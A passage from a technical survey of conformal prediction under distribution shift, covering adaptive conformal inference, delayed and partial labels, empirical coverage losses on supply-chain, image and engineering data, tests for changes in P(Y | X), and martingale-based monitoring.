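If αₜ falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so it can't miss and αₜ goes back up. If αₜ rises above 1, the set is empty, so it always misses and αₜ goes back down. Because each step is smaller than γ, αₜ stays between −γ and 1+γ.

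The long-run guarantee follows by adding up the updates from step 1 to step T:

αₜ₌T₊₁ − α₁ = γ × (Tα − number of misses).

Dividing by γT gives

miss rate − α = (α₁ − αₜ₌T₊₁) / (γT).

Since the final level lies between −γ and 1+γ, the miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ) / (γT).

For α₁ = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and T = 10,000, this is 0.905/50, or about 1.8 percentage points. Coverage can fall short by at most 0.2 points, because it falls short only if the level has dropped, and the level can drop by at most 0.105. Over the 10,000 steps, coverage is therefore between 89.8% and 91.8%.

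This proof assumes nothing about the data, so the inputs and the relation can change at every step, even if an adversary picks them. The proof also holds when the scores are uninformative, but it relies on infinite sets as a last resort. Suppose the user keeps the old calibration scores, none of which exceeds 2, in the target with 80% B and errors up to 4. Intervals of ±2 cover 60% of cases, so at least three quarters of the sets would have to be infinite to bring coverage up to 90%. Gibbs and Candès therefore advise updating the scores and the model with recent data as well.

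They tested the method on daily stock volatility, using the previous 1,250 trading days for each prediction, and measured coverage over 500-day windows. With a fixed level, coverage strayed far from 90%, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage varied no more than chance would explain. The four stocks in the main comparison were chosen from 12 because the fixed level had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive level did well on all 12. The method was also tested on a replay of the 2020 US election night, with about 3,000 counties reporting roughly from east to west. The adaptive level kept coverage near 90%, while the fixed level failed when the reporting moved into a new time zone.

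When Gibbs and Candès used the volatility errors as scores without dividing them by the predicted volatility, coverage fluctuated much more, because the distribution of the scores now changed with the market.

### What a long-run average can hide

Average coverage of 90% over 10,000 cases allows 1,000 misses, and they may come close together. If the prediction sets miss 100 cases in a row and cover 90.9% of the rest, the average is still 90%.

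Adaptive conformal inference limits such runs, but not tightly. Starting from αₜ = 0.1 with γ = 0.005, the set becomes infinite after 23 misses in a row. If the sets first cover 1,000 cases in a row, αₜ rises to 0.6, and a sudden change in the relation could then cause 134 consecutive misses. For a window of 250 cases in the middle of a long run, the argument above allows a gap of up to 81 points between coverage and its target, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

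Average coverage can also be right because sets that are too wide alternate with sets that are too narrow. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, credit this criticism to Bastani and colleagues. A larger step size shortens the runs of misses but makes the sets fluctuate more, and the best choice depends on how fast the data are changing, which the user doesn't know. Gibbs and Candès therefore run the method with several step sizes at once and favour the ones that have recently done best. This lets the step size grow after an abrupt change, and they bound the error over local stretches of time in terms of how fast the ideal level moves. In tests on stock volatility and Covid-19 case counts, they found no sign that the coverage came from errors cancelling out.

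### Late labels

A hospital that predicts survival after a year has to wait a year for each label. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse the case in which every label arrives τ steps after the prediction. The update becomes

αₜ₊τ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

With τ = 5, the level at step 6 depends on the result at step 1, the level at step 11 on the result at step 6, and so on. The method therefore amounts to five separate copies of adaptive conformal inference, each run on a fifth of the cases. The error bound becomes τ times as large. For γ = 0.005, T = 10,000 and τ = 10, it rises from 1.8 to 18 points. The possible shortfall in coverage rises from 0.2 to about 2 points if every copy starts at level 0.1.

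How much a delay in receiving labels matters depends on how long old errors remain informative. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time it takes the correlation between errors to fall to about 37%. If the correlation shrinks by 1% per step, this takes 99.5 steps, so a delay of ten steps is short. At 40% per step it takes about two, and labels delayed by ten steps are outdated when they arrive. In simulations with such correlated errors, the ratio explained the quality of the intervals much better than the delay alone. It was less useful when the spread of the errors changed over time or the data switched between regimes.

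A user can also keep a single level and update it whenever a label arrives. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that delays of up to D rounds make the step-size terms in this approach's guarantee D times as large. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes that delays can make the updates overshoot, because the user makes several predictions before seeing the effect of a change. Tracking many unresolved predictions also takes resources. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies how to choose which ones to follow when the user can't follow them all.

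Delayed labels do more harm when the delay depends on the label. A lender learns of a default within months but needs years to confirm that a loan was repaid, so the first labels to arrive include too many defaults. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which develops a method for monitoring prediction sets, extends one of its guarantees to late labels, but only when the delays are unrelated to whether the sets miss the true label.

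### Selected labels

Often only some cases get labels. Suppose all the labels come from group A in the target where group B makes up 80% of cases and has errors up to 4. Ordinary conformal prediction on these labels gives a threshold of 0.9, which covers 90% of A but only 22.5% of B, or 36% overall.

Reweighting can correct this imbalance if people chose which cases to label using only the recorded inputs and every kind of input has some labels. It fails when, for example, doctors order biopsies partly because of signs they don't record, since this creates a concept shift within the target.

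Sometimes the user sees the answer only when the set contains it. For example, a shop that displays a few products learns what a customer wanted only if the customer buys one of them. Adaptive conformal inference can still run, because it uses only whether each set missed the answer. But a calibration sample of observed answers would contain no misses, so its scores would be too low. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) addresses this problem for data that can change arbitrarily, whereas earlier methods assumed independent draws from one distribution.

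Random selection is much safer. If each label has a known chance of arriving, the user can divide each update by that chance, which keeps the average update correct but makes individual updates larger. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends adaptive conformal inference to labels that arrive only some of the time.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) considers an even harder case, in which the user never learns the answer for any case that received a prediction set. For example, a cheap monitor might screen most of a language model's inputs and pass the rest to a person, whose verdicts are the only labels. In each of T rounds, the method passes the case on for labelling with probability T^(−1/3). Each label shows which thresholds from a list of candidates would have given a set containing the answer, and the method gradually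 favours those that do so with small sets.

In each round, a threshold gets a reward between β and 1 if it covers the answer and 0 if it misses, and stricter thresholds get larger rewards for covering it. The threshold that always returns every label gets β per round, so the best threshold averages at least β. The method's expected total reward falls short of the best threshold's by a limited amount. Since each covered answer adds at most 1 to the total, the method's expected coverage rate is at least β minus the shortfall per round.

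With 100 candidate thresholds, the bound on the shortfall over T rounds is about 5.3 × T^(−1/3). Over a million rounds, the bound is 5.3 percentage points and the method uses about 10,000 labels. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 25 points and the method uses about 460 labels. These figures count every case passed to a person as a miss, so coverage among the cases that receive a set is somewhat better.

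## How much coverage real shifts cost

Methods that need no target labels depend on assumptions about the input-output relation, most commonly that it stays fixed. Researchers can check this assumption on datasets with labels from both before and after a shift. But they need to measure more than coverage, because a change in the inputs can lower coverage even when the relation stays fixed. In the two-group example, a change in the inputs lowers coverage from 90% to 60%, and a change in the relation lowers it further, to 40%.

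### One event, eight different losses

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) measured coverage during the Covid-19 pandemic on eight tasks using supply-chain records, such as predicting the payment terms of a sale. Lee trained classifiers on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on half of the records from February to July, and tested them on the other half and on later records. The table gives average coverage over 50 training runs for the two test sets, in that order, against a target of 90%.

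| Task | Possible labels | February–July 2020 | After July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Delivery terms, per sale | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

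All eight tasks went through the same event, but coverage fell by more than 70 points on three of them and hardly changed on another. Coverage also varied widely between models trained on the same data. On the three worst tasks, Lee's confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of 27 to 33 points between training runs.

Coverage loss also depended on the choice of score. Adding a penalty for low-ranked labels cut the loss for sales groups from 73.5 points to 10.4 but slightly increased it for shipping conditions. Adaptive conformal inference, which uses labels as they arrive, raised coverage by 48 to 72 points on the three worst tasks, but its prediction sets for sales groups contained 74–89% of all 459 labels.

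Lee did not separate changes in the inputs from changes in the relation. New inputs are one possible cause of the lost coverage. For shipping conditions and sales groups, the model relied most on the document number of the sale, and only about 2% of these numbers appeared in both the training and test periods. But document numbers are new in any period, and when Lee repeated the experiment on records from 2018 and 2019, the losses were 6 to 143 times smaller. New numbers alone therefore probably don't explain the original losses, though the comparison isn't exact because the repeat had a different training period. In the original experiment, the calibration records came from the pandemic itself, so the losses reflect what changed after its first few months.

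### Losses that an average hides

Overall coverage can look fine even when coverage is poor for some classes. Han and colleagues tested this on recordings of human actions and on images, again with a 90% target. They compared using a single threshold set from source labels with using a separate source threshold for each class.

| Shift | Classes | Single threshold, overall | Single threshold, worst class | Separate thresholds, overall | Separate thresholds, worst class |
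|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people | 60 | 88.1% | 69.9% | 88.1% | 77.2% |
| New camera angles | 60 | 92.4% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 87.5% |
| New dataset and sensor | 5 | 50.1% | 0.0% | 49.4% | 0.1% |
| Noise added to images | 100 | 83.8% | 38.7% | 82.4% | 66.9% |
| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1% | 19.2% | 97.4% | 86.4% |
| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2% | 45.6% | 94.5% | 61.7% |

Coverage rose above the target in both shifts from drawings to photographs, probably because photographs are easier to classify. But with a single threshold, the sets for one class of object omitted the correct label four times in five. Using a separate threshold for each class raised coverage to at least 86.4% in every class, but it also increased the average set size from 1.6 labels to 3.3. In the shift from sketches, the average rose from 4.9 labels to 13.9.

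Label shift alone can't explain some of these failures. Under label shift, using a separate threshold for each class maintains coverage in every class and therefore overall. With the new sensor, separate thresholds covered only 49.4% of cases, so the distribution of inputs within classes must have changed. Either a covariate shift or a less restricted joint shift could cause this, and Han and colleagues say the failures aren't enough to determine the mechanism.

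With density-ratio weights, coverage on the recordings of new people rose in many classes, which suggests that the change in inputs caused part of the loss. Some classes still stayed well below 90%.

### Missing inputs and changed relations

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested 12 methods of forming 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They designed the tests to separate different causes, and they tuned every method on source data only. Each dataset had one test with no shift, one with a mild shift and one with a hard shift.

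In five datasets, the mild shift was a pure covariate shift. In the concrete data, for example, the target contained more old samples than the source, but both included samples of all ages. The hard shift in these datasets removed the overlap between source and target. Models trained on concrete up to 28 days old predicted the strength of older concrete, and models trained on ships at low speeds made predictions for higher speeds.

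In the other two datasets, the hard shift changed the input-output relation while the inputs still overlapped. One model predicted the remaining life of jet engines and was then applied to engines with a new kind of fault. The other converted readings from a cheap air sensor into carbon monoxide levels, first in milder months and then in winter.

The table shows average coverage for the four conformal methods. The figures for the weighted method include only finite intervals.

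| How the method sets interval width | No shift | Mild shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same width everywhere | 96% | 89% | 48% |
| Quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% |
| Quantile regression, with density-ratio weights | 96% | 95% | 88% |

Weighting did what the theory predicts under the mild shift, but it often returned infinite intervals. In a small dataset on yachts, where the effective sample size was only seven, 76% of intervals were infinite. Using the exact density ratio didn't help. Across the six datasets with a known ratio, 28% of intervals were infinite with exact weights and 26% with estimated ones. This suggests that the infinite intervals came mainly from a shortage of relevant calibration cases rather than errors in the weights.

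Under the hard shifts, a lack of overlap between source and target inputs reduced coverage more than a changed relation did. Among the 11 methods that always return a finite interval, average coverage was 46% on the five datasets without overlap and 81% on the two with a new relation. Coverage can fail even when the relation stays fixed, as it did on the heating data. A simulator produced the heating loads, so the relation between a building's design and its load never changed. But the target buildings had more glass than any in the source, and methods that use decision trees covered only 2–4% of them. A tree gives the same prediction for every input beyond the range of its training data. The trees predicted an average load of about 22.8 units, when the true average was 25.4.

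Weighted conformal prediction correctly returned infinite intervals for 98% of cases in the five datasets without overlap. Its few finite intervals sometimes covered too few cases. In the concrete dataset, they covered 67%, although only about eight cases per run had finite intervals.

The evidence on changed relations comes from just two datasets, and their results differ. Constant-width intervals still covered 94% of readings from engines with the new fault, so a new relation can leave coverage almost unchanged. For the air sensor, coverage ranged from 71% to 92% depending on the method. Coverage was already low in December and stayed low through March.

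In the winter sensor data, the inputs and their relation to the output probably both changed, although the design suggests a change in the relation alone. At most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range on any one input, but the effective sample size was 33, compared with 579 without a shift, so the combinations of inputs had changed a lot.

A mistake in splitting the data can look like the effect of a shift. When Lawal and colleagues put readings from the same engine in both the training and calibration samples, coverage of constant-width intervals on new engines fell from 96% to 90% without any shift. The model had been trained on other readings from the calibration engines, so its errors on them were smaller than its errors on new engines.

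Missing inputs are also a likely problem when a language model is given harder questions. The right answer to a physics problem doesn't depend on which benchmark contains it, but a set of school mathematics problems contains no similar questions. There was a similar lack of overlap between the language-model judges' tasks in Afrin and Shihab's study.

*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) calibrated prediction sets for a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Each set contains the answers the model gives most often when it attempts a problem several times. With a target of 88%, coverage was 87.9% on new school problems, 83.6% on harder algebra, 76.8% on a wider range of competition problems and 70.4% on graduate-level science. The study did not test whether the decline came from a change in the inputs or in the input-output relation.

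The last figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Unless the threshold is at its maximum, a set can contain only answers that the model has produced. The paper's settings imply that, before training, the model produced the right answer within 32 attempts on about 57% of the science questions. Coverage of 70.4% would require training on school mathematics to have raised this share to at least 70%. Another table gives the target for school mathematics as 84%, not 88%. The steady decline is plausible, but the exact sizes of the losses are uncertain.

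### How often the relation changes

Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong examined this question for tabular data in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). According to the summary in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), they found that input shifts dominate in image data, while changes in P(Y | X) are common in tables. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) draws the same contrast. It explains that people label images consistently, so a photograph of a cat gets the same label wherever it was taken, while tables often leave out variables that affect the answer.

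Suppose a table records people's age and education but not whether a large, well-paying employer is nearby. Among people with a given age and education, 60% earn a high income if there is such an employer and 20% if there isn't. In a region where half of these people live near one, 40% of them earn a high income. Where only a tenth do, the figure is

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24.

The recorded inputs are identical, but P(Y | X) has fallen from 40% to 24%. If the table had a column for the employer, this would be a covariate shift. So whether a relation counts as fixed depends on both what happened in the world and which columns the table has.

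Experiments on people show a similar pattern. Researchers often use results from one site to predict a treatment's effect at another, after adjusting for differences in the participants. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) cites a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which changes in recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

Given these findings, it is risky to assume by default that the relation stays fixed in tabular data about people. But the findings can't be used to estimate what share of deployments will have a changed relation, because the datasets aren't a random sample of deployments. Researchers need labels from both sides of a shift, so they can't include cases where labels never arrive. They may also prefer shifts that cause visible damage. The 2024 survey itself questions whether shifts defined by ready-made categories,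 such as data source, represent real conditions well.

The number of shifts can also make the evidence look larger than it is. The 2024 study of tables considers 7,650 shifts between places, but they all come from three datasets. Taking every ordered pair of 51 places in each dataset would give that total (3 × 51 × 50), so each place would appear in many shifts. Studies of this kind also usually measure accuracy, which can fall without any loss of coverage if the prediction sets are wide enough.

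For a single deployment with some target labels, a user can directly measure what caused a drop in performance. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits the drop into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed input-output relation, and applies this method to predicting employment from census data. Reweighting old data may be enough if the inputs caused the drop, while a changed relation may require adding a missing variable or collecting new labels.

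### Whether the visible shift predicts the hidden one

A user without target labels can still measure how far the inputs have shifted. If large input shifts usually came with large changes in the input-output relation, this measurement would give a rough idea of how much the relation had changed.

Lee found that three standard measures of input shift detected a change on all eight supply-chain tasks, but their correlation with the loss of coverage was at most 0.19. Two limitations weaken this evidence against the measures. One of them, based on how well a classifier separates old records from new ones, had almost no room to vary because the separation was almost perfect on every task. Coverage also depends on the model, so the correlation could be low even if input shifts did predict changes in the input-output relation.

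Lee found a better predictor of lost coverage, which is the share of the model's feature importance that belongs to its most important input. Its rank correlation with lost coverage was 0.83 on the eight tasks and 0.85 after Lee added eight other datasets. However, four of the added datasets had no real shift, so their small losses barely test the idea. On the original tasks, none of the four other measures of concentration Lee tried had a statistically significant correlation with lost coverage. With random forests instead of boosted trees, the correlation for the top input's share was only 0.30.

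Jin and colleagues report more hopeful results for averages. They used 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same psychology experiments. For each pair of sites, they used the full data from one to predict the result at the other, then compared the prediction with the true result. Intervals that assumed no shift covered fewer of the true results than their 95% target. Adjusting for age, education, political views and other recorded inputs didn't fix this, and sometimes lowered coverage further because the adjusted intervals understated the remaining uncertainty.

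The hidden shift was still usually smaller than the visible one when both were measured on a suitable scale. Suppose people in Boston score 50 on average in an experiment and people in Paris score 53. Based on the Boston data, people with the ages and incomes found in Paris would score 51. So one point of the three-point difference comes from the inputs and the other two come from the relation.

To measure the hidden shift, Jin and colleagues divide the two points by the standard deviation of scores around their predicted values. If that is 20, the hidden shift is 0.1. For the visible shift, they divide the change in each input's average by the input's standard deviation, and take the root mean square. If average age differs by 0.3 standard deviations and average income by 0.1, the visible shift is

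√((0.3² + 0.1²) / 2) = 0.22.

The hidden shift is less than half the size of the visible shift, even though it accounts for most of the difference in scores. Recorded inputs can therefore explain little of a difference between sites and still indicate how large the unexplained part might be.

The ratio of the hidden shift to the visible one was roughly normally distributed across pairs of sites, and Jin and colleagues suggest 0.75 as a reasonable standard deviation. Under that approximation, the hidden shift is larger than the visible one in about 18% of pairs, and 95% confidence requires allowing for a hidden shift about 1.5 times as large as the visible one. Intervals that used the link between the two shifts reached their target coverage and were much shorter than worst-case intervals.

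Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which many small, unrelated chance events make some kinds of people slightly more common at a site and others slightly less. These events don't systematically affect some variables more than others, so they shift recorded and unrecorded characteristics by similar amounts relative to their usual spread. The shift in the recorded characteristics therefore indicates how strong the disturbance was. Treatment is randomly assigned in the same way at every site, so the part of the outcome's variation that comes from assignment doesn't shift, which further reduces the hidden shift.

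Some of the agreement may come from sampling noise. Under their model, the estimates of both shifts contain noise of the same size on the standard scale. Two small samples from one population would therefore appear to have visible and hidden shifts of similar size, even though there is no real shift between them.

The larger problem is that many shifts don't consist of small accidental differences. The laboratories in these projects all tried to follow the same procedure. Jin and colleagues warn that their model may not apply if, for example, one study recruits students and another recruits only middle-aged people. They also studied average effects, so their limit doesn't translate directly into coverage for individual predictions.

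The hospital that adopts a better drug is an even clearer exception. Its visible shift is zero, so a radius chosen from that shift would also be zero and would not protect against the change in the input-output relation.

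## Detecting a change in the inputs and a change in the relation

A hospital sees its new patients' charts immediately but learns their outcomes later, if at all. It can test whether the inputs have changed using the charts alone. To test whether the relation has changed, it also needs outcomes and an assumption about how outcomes depend on charts. Checking coverage also requires outcomes, but it doesn't require that kind of assumption.

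### Comparing two sets of inputs

The classifier two-sample test is a common way to detect a change in the inputs. The user tags source inputs 0 and target inputs 1, as when estimating a density ratio, then trains a classifier to predict the tag on half of each sample and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the two distributions are the same, the inputs contain no information about the tags, so the accuracy should be close to 50% when the samples are the same size.

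When group B grows from 20% to 80% of cases, the best classifier labels B cases "target" and A cases "source", and is right 80% of the time. With 50 held-out inputs from each sample, the accuracy of random guessing has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of five percentage points, so 80% is six standard deviations above chance.

The user can control the false alarm rate by comparing the classifier's real accuracy with its accuracy under many random shuffles of the held-out tags. If the distributions are the same, shuffling makes no difference on average. This controls the false alarm rate for any distribution and any classifier, though a weak classifier makes the test more likely to miss a shift.

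An alarm shows that the inputs have changed, but not whether or how coverage changed. With 1,000 held-out inputs from each sample, the test would easily detect a move to 95% A, which raises coverage from 90% to 97.5%. It would also detect a new file format that doesn't affect the model's predictions. On the supply-chain records from the pandemic, a test of this kind detected a change even for the task that lost no coverage.

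The lack of an alarm isn't reassuring either, since a change like the hospital's better drug leaves the charts as they were.

### Why a changed relation is hard to prove

Suppose the hospital has outcomes from both before and after. A useful test would rarely raise an alarm when P(Y | X) is unchanged, even if P(X) has changed, and would often raise one when P(Y | X) is different. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026) prove in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that no such test exists for continuous inputs without further assumptions. If a test has a false alarm rate of at most 5% for every pair of distributions with densities and the same P(Y | X), it detects any given change in P(Y | X) at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time. The theorem holds at every sample size, and even if all the values lie within known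 limits.

For any source and target with different relations, we can divide the input space into cells so small that two labelled cases are very unlikely to share one, then mark each cell "old" or "new" by a coin toss. We can then construct a second world in which source inputs almost always fall in old cells and target inputs almost always fall in new ones. In this world, answers follow the old (source) relation in old cells and the new (target) relation in new cells, whichever population a case comes from. P(Y | X) is therefore the same in both populations, so this world has only a covariate shift, and the test must raise an alarm no more than 5% of the time.

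The labelled data look the same as in the first world. Source cases have answers that follow the old relation, and target cases have answers that follow the new one. Only the marks on the cells differ, and they were random. Since each occupied cell contains a single case, no pattern in the data could reveal the marks. Averaged over all the coin tosses, the test must therefore raise an alarm as often in the second world as in the first. That rate is at most 5% in every version of the second world, so it is also at most 5% in the first.

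Lee and colleagues reach the theorem by a different route, adapting a similar result that Shah and Peters proved in 2020. That result concerns tests of conditional independence, which are tests of whether two quantities are still related once a third is known. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with two quantities that both contain the thirtieth decimal place of a third. Unless the analyst knows to check that digit, the two seem strongly related and the third seems irrelevant. Testing whether P(Y | X) has changed is the same kind of problem, because it means testing whether Y is related to the population a case comes from once X is known. But Shah and Peters assumed that each case's population is random, whereas here the number of cases from each population is fixed in advance, so Lee and colleagues needed an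 extra step to apply the result.

The two worlds are equally bad for the user. The second is a covariate shift in theory, but the source data contain almost no cases in the new cells, so reweighting wouldn't restore useful prediction sets.

The theorem doesn't apply when inputs take only a few values, because many cases then share each value. In the two-group example, the user can compare errors within each group. If B's errors now range up to 4 instead of 2, seven labelled target cases from B have an over 99% chance of including an error above 2.

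Relations that change from one tiny cell to the next are contrived, and He and colleagues doubt that they explain why tests of conditional independence so often fail in practice. These tests estimate how each quantity depends on X and then check whether the remaining errors are related. They usually fail by raising false alarms, because if the estimates miss part of the effect of X, the errors can be related for that reason alone. He and colleagues prove that a test given the true dependence on X could control false alarms and still detect changes, so the difficulty comes entirely from having to estimate that dependence. They also found that tuning a test to detect more real effects can make false alarms more common.

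### What assumptions make possible

Lee and colleagues offer two general ways to build a test. The first treats the population as a third variable and uses any existing test of conditional independence. Those tests require the number of cases from each population to be random, so the user discards a few cases. With 1,000 cases in the smaller sample and a 5% limit on each sample's chance of running short, the method keeps 91% of the data. The second reweights one sample by the density ratio so that its inputs match the other's. If the relation is the same, the joint distributions of inputs and answers then match too, and an ordinary two-sample test can compare them. This second method requires an accurate estimate of the ratio.

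Hu and Lei's (2024) weighted rank test is a special case of the reweighting approach. It scores each case by estimating how much more likely its answer is under one population's relation than under the other's. It then ranks cases from one sample among those from the other, weighting each case by its density ratio. If the relation is the same and the weights are right, the ranks are spread evenly between zero and one and average one half, but if the relation has changed, they tend to fall on one side of one half.

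Kernel methods compare the answers of cases with similar inputs. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *A Nonparametric Two-sample Conditional Distribution Test*, measure the difference between the two relations at an input x by

2 E|Y₁ − Y₂| − E|Y₁ − Y₁′| − E|Y₂ − Y₂′|,

where Y₁ and Y₁′ are independent answers from the first population at x, and Y₂ and Y₂′ are independent answers from the second. The result is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For yes/no outcomes with rates a and b, it equals 2(a − b)², so a rise in the disease rate from 60% to 90% gives 0.18.

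Since the data rarely contain two cases with the same input, the test averages over nearby ones. To justify this, Yan and Zhang assume that the densities change smoothly with x, which rules out the tiny cells in the proof. But with more input variables, the nearest cases are farther away, and the averaging blurs differences between them. With four or more variables, the resulting bias doesn't become negligible even in large samples. The calculation is also slow, because the number of operations grows with the fourth power of the sample size.

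Zhu and Zhao (2026), in *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions*, avoid this averaging with a technique from generative modelling called flow matching. The technique learns how to turn random noise into realistic answers. Draw a noise value Z₀ and a time t between 0 and 1, and mix the noise with a real answer:

Zₜ = (1 − t)Z₀ + tY.

The direction from the noise Z₀ to the answer Y is Y − Z₀. The average of this direction, given t, Zₜ and X, defines a flow that carries the noise to the distribution of Y given X. Under mild conditions, two populations have the same P(Y | X) exactly when they have the same average directions.

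The test pools the two samples and trains two neural networks on t, Zₜ and X. One predicts which population a case comes from, and the other predicts the direction Y − Z₀. If P(Y | X) is the same in both populations, the product of the two prediction errors averages zero at every value of t, Zₜ and X. The test checks this on cases the networks weren't trained on. The networks' estimation errors matter little if their product shrinks faster than 1/√n, so one network can learn slowly if the other learns quickly. The false alarm rate is guaranteed only in the limit of large samples.

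Zhu and Zhao simulated 2,000 cases from each population, with the inputs shifted between them, and set a target false alarm rate of 5%. In one simulation, the average answer rose by 0.2 standard deviations of the noise. In the other, the noise doubled, the kind of change that lowers coverage. Each table entry gives the measured false alarm rate, then how often the test detected the change. The last column is for a test by Gao and colleagues that generates artificial answers and compares them with real ones.

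| Change | Inputs | Flow matching | Hu and Lei, linear model | Gao and colleagues, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rises | 5 | 5.2%, 64.8% | 5.2%, 45.2% | 7.2%, 12.0% |
| Average rises | 100 | 5.6%, 62.4% | 2.6%, 32.2% | 2.4%, 3.2% |
| Noise doubles | 5 | 5.4%, 100% | 5.4%, 6.4% | 4.4%, 55.4% |
| Noise doubles | 100 | 6.4%, 58.4% | 47.4%, 48.0% | 6.8%, 50.8% |

The linear version of Hu and Lei's test missed the doubled noise because a linear model can't represent a change that makes both high and low answers more common. Yan and Zhang had already criticised the test for depending on the choice of model. The test's false alarm rate of 47.4% with 100 inputs probably comes from poor overlap, since the input shift in that simulation is so large that the effective sample size is far below one case. Flow matching still handled the same data well. But with 100 inputs and three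 answers to predict, the flow-matching test detected the doubled noise in 56.6% of simulations, while the test by Gao and colleagues detected it in all of them.

Zhu and Zhao also applied their test to an HIV trial in which 532 patients took one drug and 522 took two. The test found that immune-cell counts about 20 weeks later differed between the two groups, given patients' age, weight and counts at the start (p = 0.002). The trial resembles the example of the hospital that adopts a better drug. But it assigned patients to treatments at random, so the two groups had the same distribution of inputs, and the result doesn't show how well the test adjusts for an input shift in real data.

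### Testing coverage directly

Users of prediction sets often care less about whether P(Y | X) has changed than about whether coverage is still 90%. That is much easier to test, because each labelled case is simply a hit or a miss. Suppose the user labels 600 random cases from the target and raises an alarm if fewer than 85% of the sets contain the true answer. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average of n independent hits and misses is at least t below its expected value, or at least t above it, to

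exp(−2nt²).

For n = 600 and t = 0.05, the Hoeffding bound is exp(−3), or just under 5%. The test therefore has less than a 5% chance of a false alarm if coverage is 90%, and less than a 5% chance of missing a drop to 80%. The bound is conservative, and under a normal approximation about 130 labels would be enough.

The number of inputs and the smoothness of the relation make no difference here. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Lee and colleagues, because the two worlds in the argument above have practically the same coverage, so a test of coverage doesn't need to tell them apart. For the same reason, such a test can't show whether new inputs or a new relation caused a loss of coverage.

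### Monitoring as a series of bets

The 600-label test is valid if the user runs it once, but a user who repeats it every day will eventually get a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2022), using a standard test with a 10% false alarm rate. When they rechecked it as data arrived, the chance of at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%. The user can divide the 10% among the tests, but each test then becomes very strict. Under one common scheme, the twentieth test has a false alarm rate of only 0.015%.

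Conformal test martingales solve this problem by treating the monitoring as a series of bets. When a new case receives its label, the user computes a p-value, which is the share of scores at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and earlier p-values don't help to predict it. The user starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against this. For example, a bet on small p-values multiplies the money by

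1.5 − p.

This averages 1 when p is uniform, so the game is fair. Ville's inequality implies that a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 100. The user can therefore check after every case and raise an alarm when the money reaches 100, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

If scores become larger, small p-values become more common and the money grows. Suppose the calibration sample is large, B's share rises to 80% and its errors range up to 4. The money then grows by about 22% per case on average and reaches 100 after about 23 labelled cases. In practice, the user doesn't know which way scores will move, so they spread the money over several bets.

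But the monitor also raises an alarm if only the mix of groups changes. If B's errors still range from 0 to 2, the money reaches 100 after about 49 cases, even though reweighting alone would restore coverage.

### Splitting the evidence by label

Vovk splits the evidence from such bets into two parts. For the first, he compares each new score only with the scores of earlier cases that have the same label, so the p-values detect changes in X given Y. For the second, he gives every case with the same label the same score, so the p-values can detect only changes in how often labels occur. If the data are exchangeable, the two series of p-values are independent, so multiplying the winnings from both also gives a fair game.

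The test data were 9,298 images of handwritten digits in their original order, with 7,291 for training followed by 2,007 for testing. An earlier martingale that didn't split the evidence had grown from 1 to more than 10¹⁸. With the same score, the bets on the images given their labels (X given Y) reached about 10¹⁰, and most of the growth came in the final 2,007 images. The bets on label frequencies ended higher than the earlier martingale. Vovk reached 5 × 10⁴³ by combining different scores for the two parts.

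This is overwhelming evidence that the order of the images matters, but the size of each part depends on the score. A small change to the score made the evidence about X given Y much stronger and the evidence about label frequencies weaker, so the two figures don't measure how much of the shift was of each kind.

The bets on X given Y are useful to someone who calibrates each class separately, because separate thresholds rely on X given Y staying fixed. They work even if labels follow a strong pattern, as letters do in English text, where "u" nearly always follows "q". But they don't single out a change in P(Y | X). If flu looks different in older patients and a clinic starts to see more of them, X given Y can change while P(Y | X) stays the same.

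### Tracking harm

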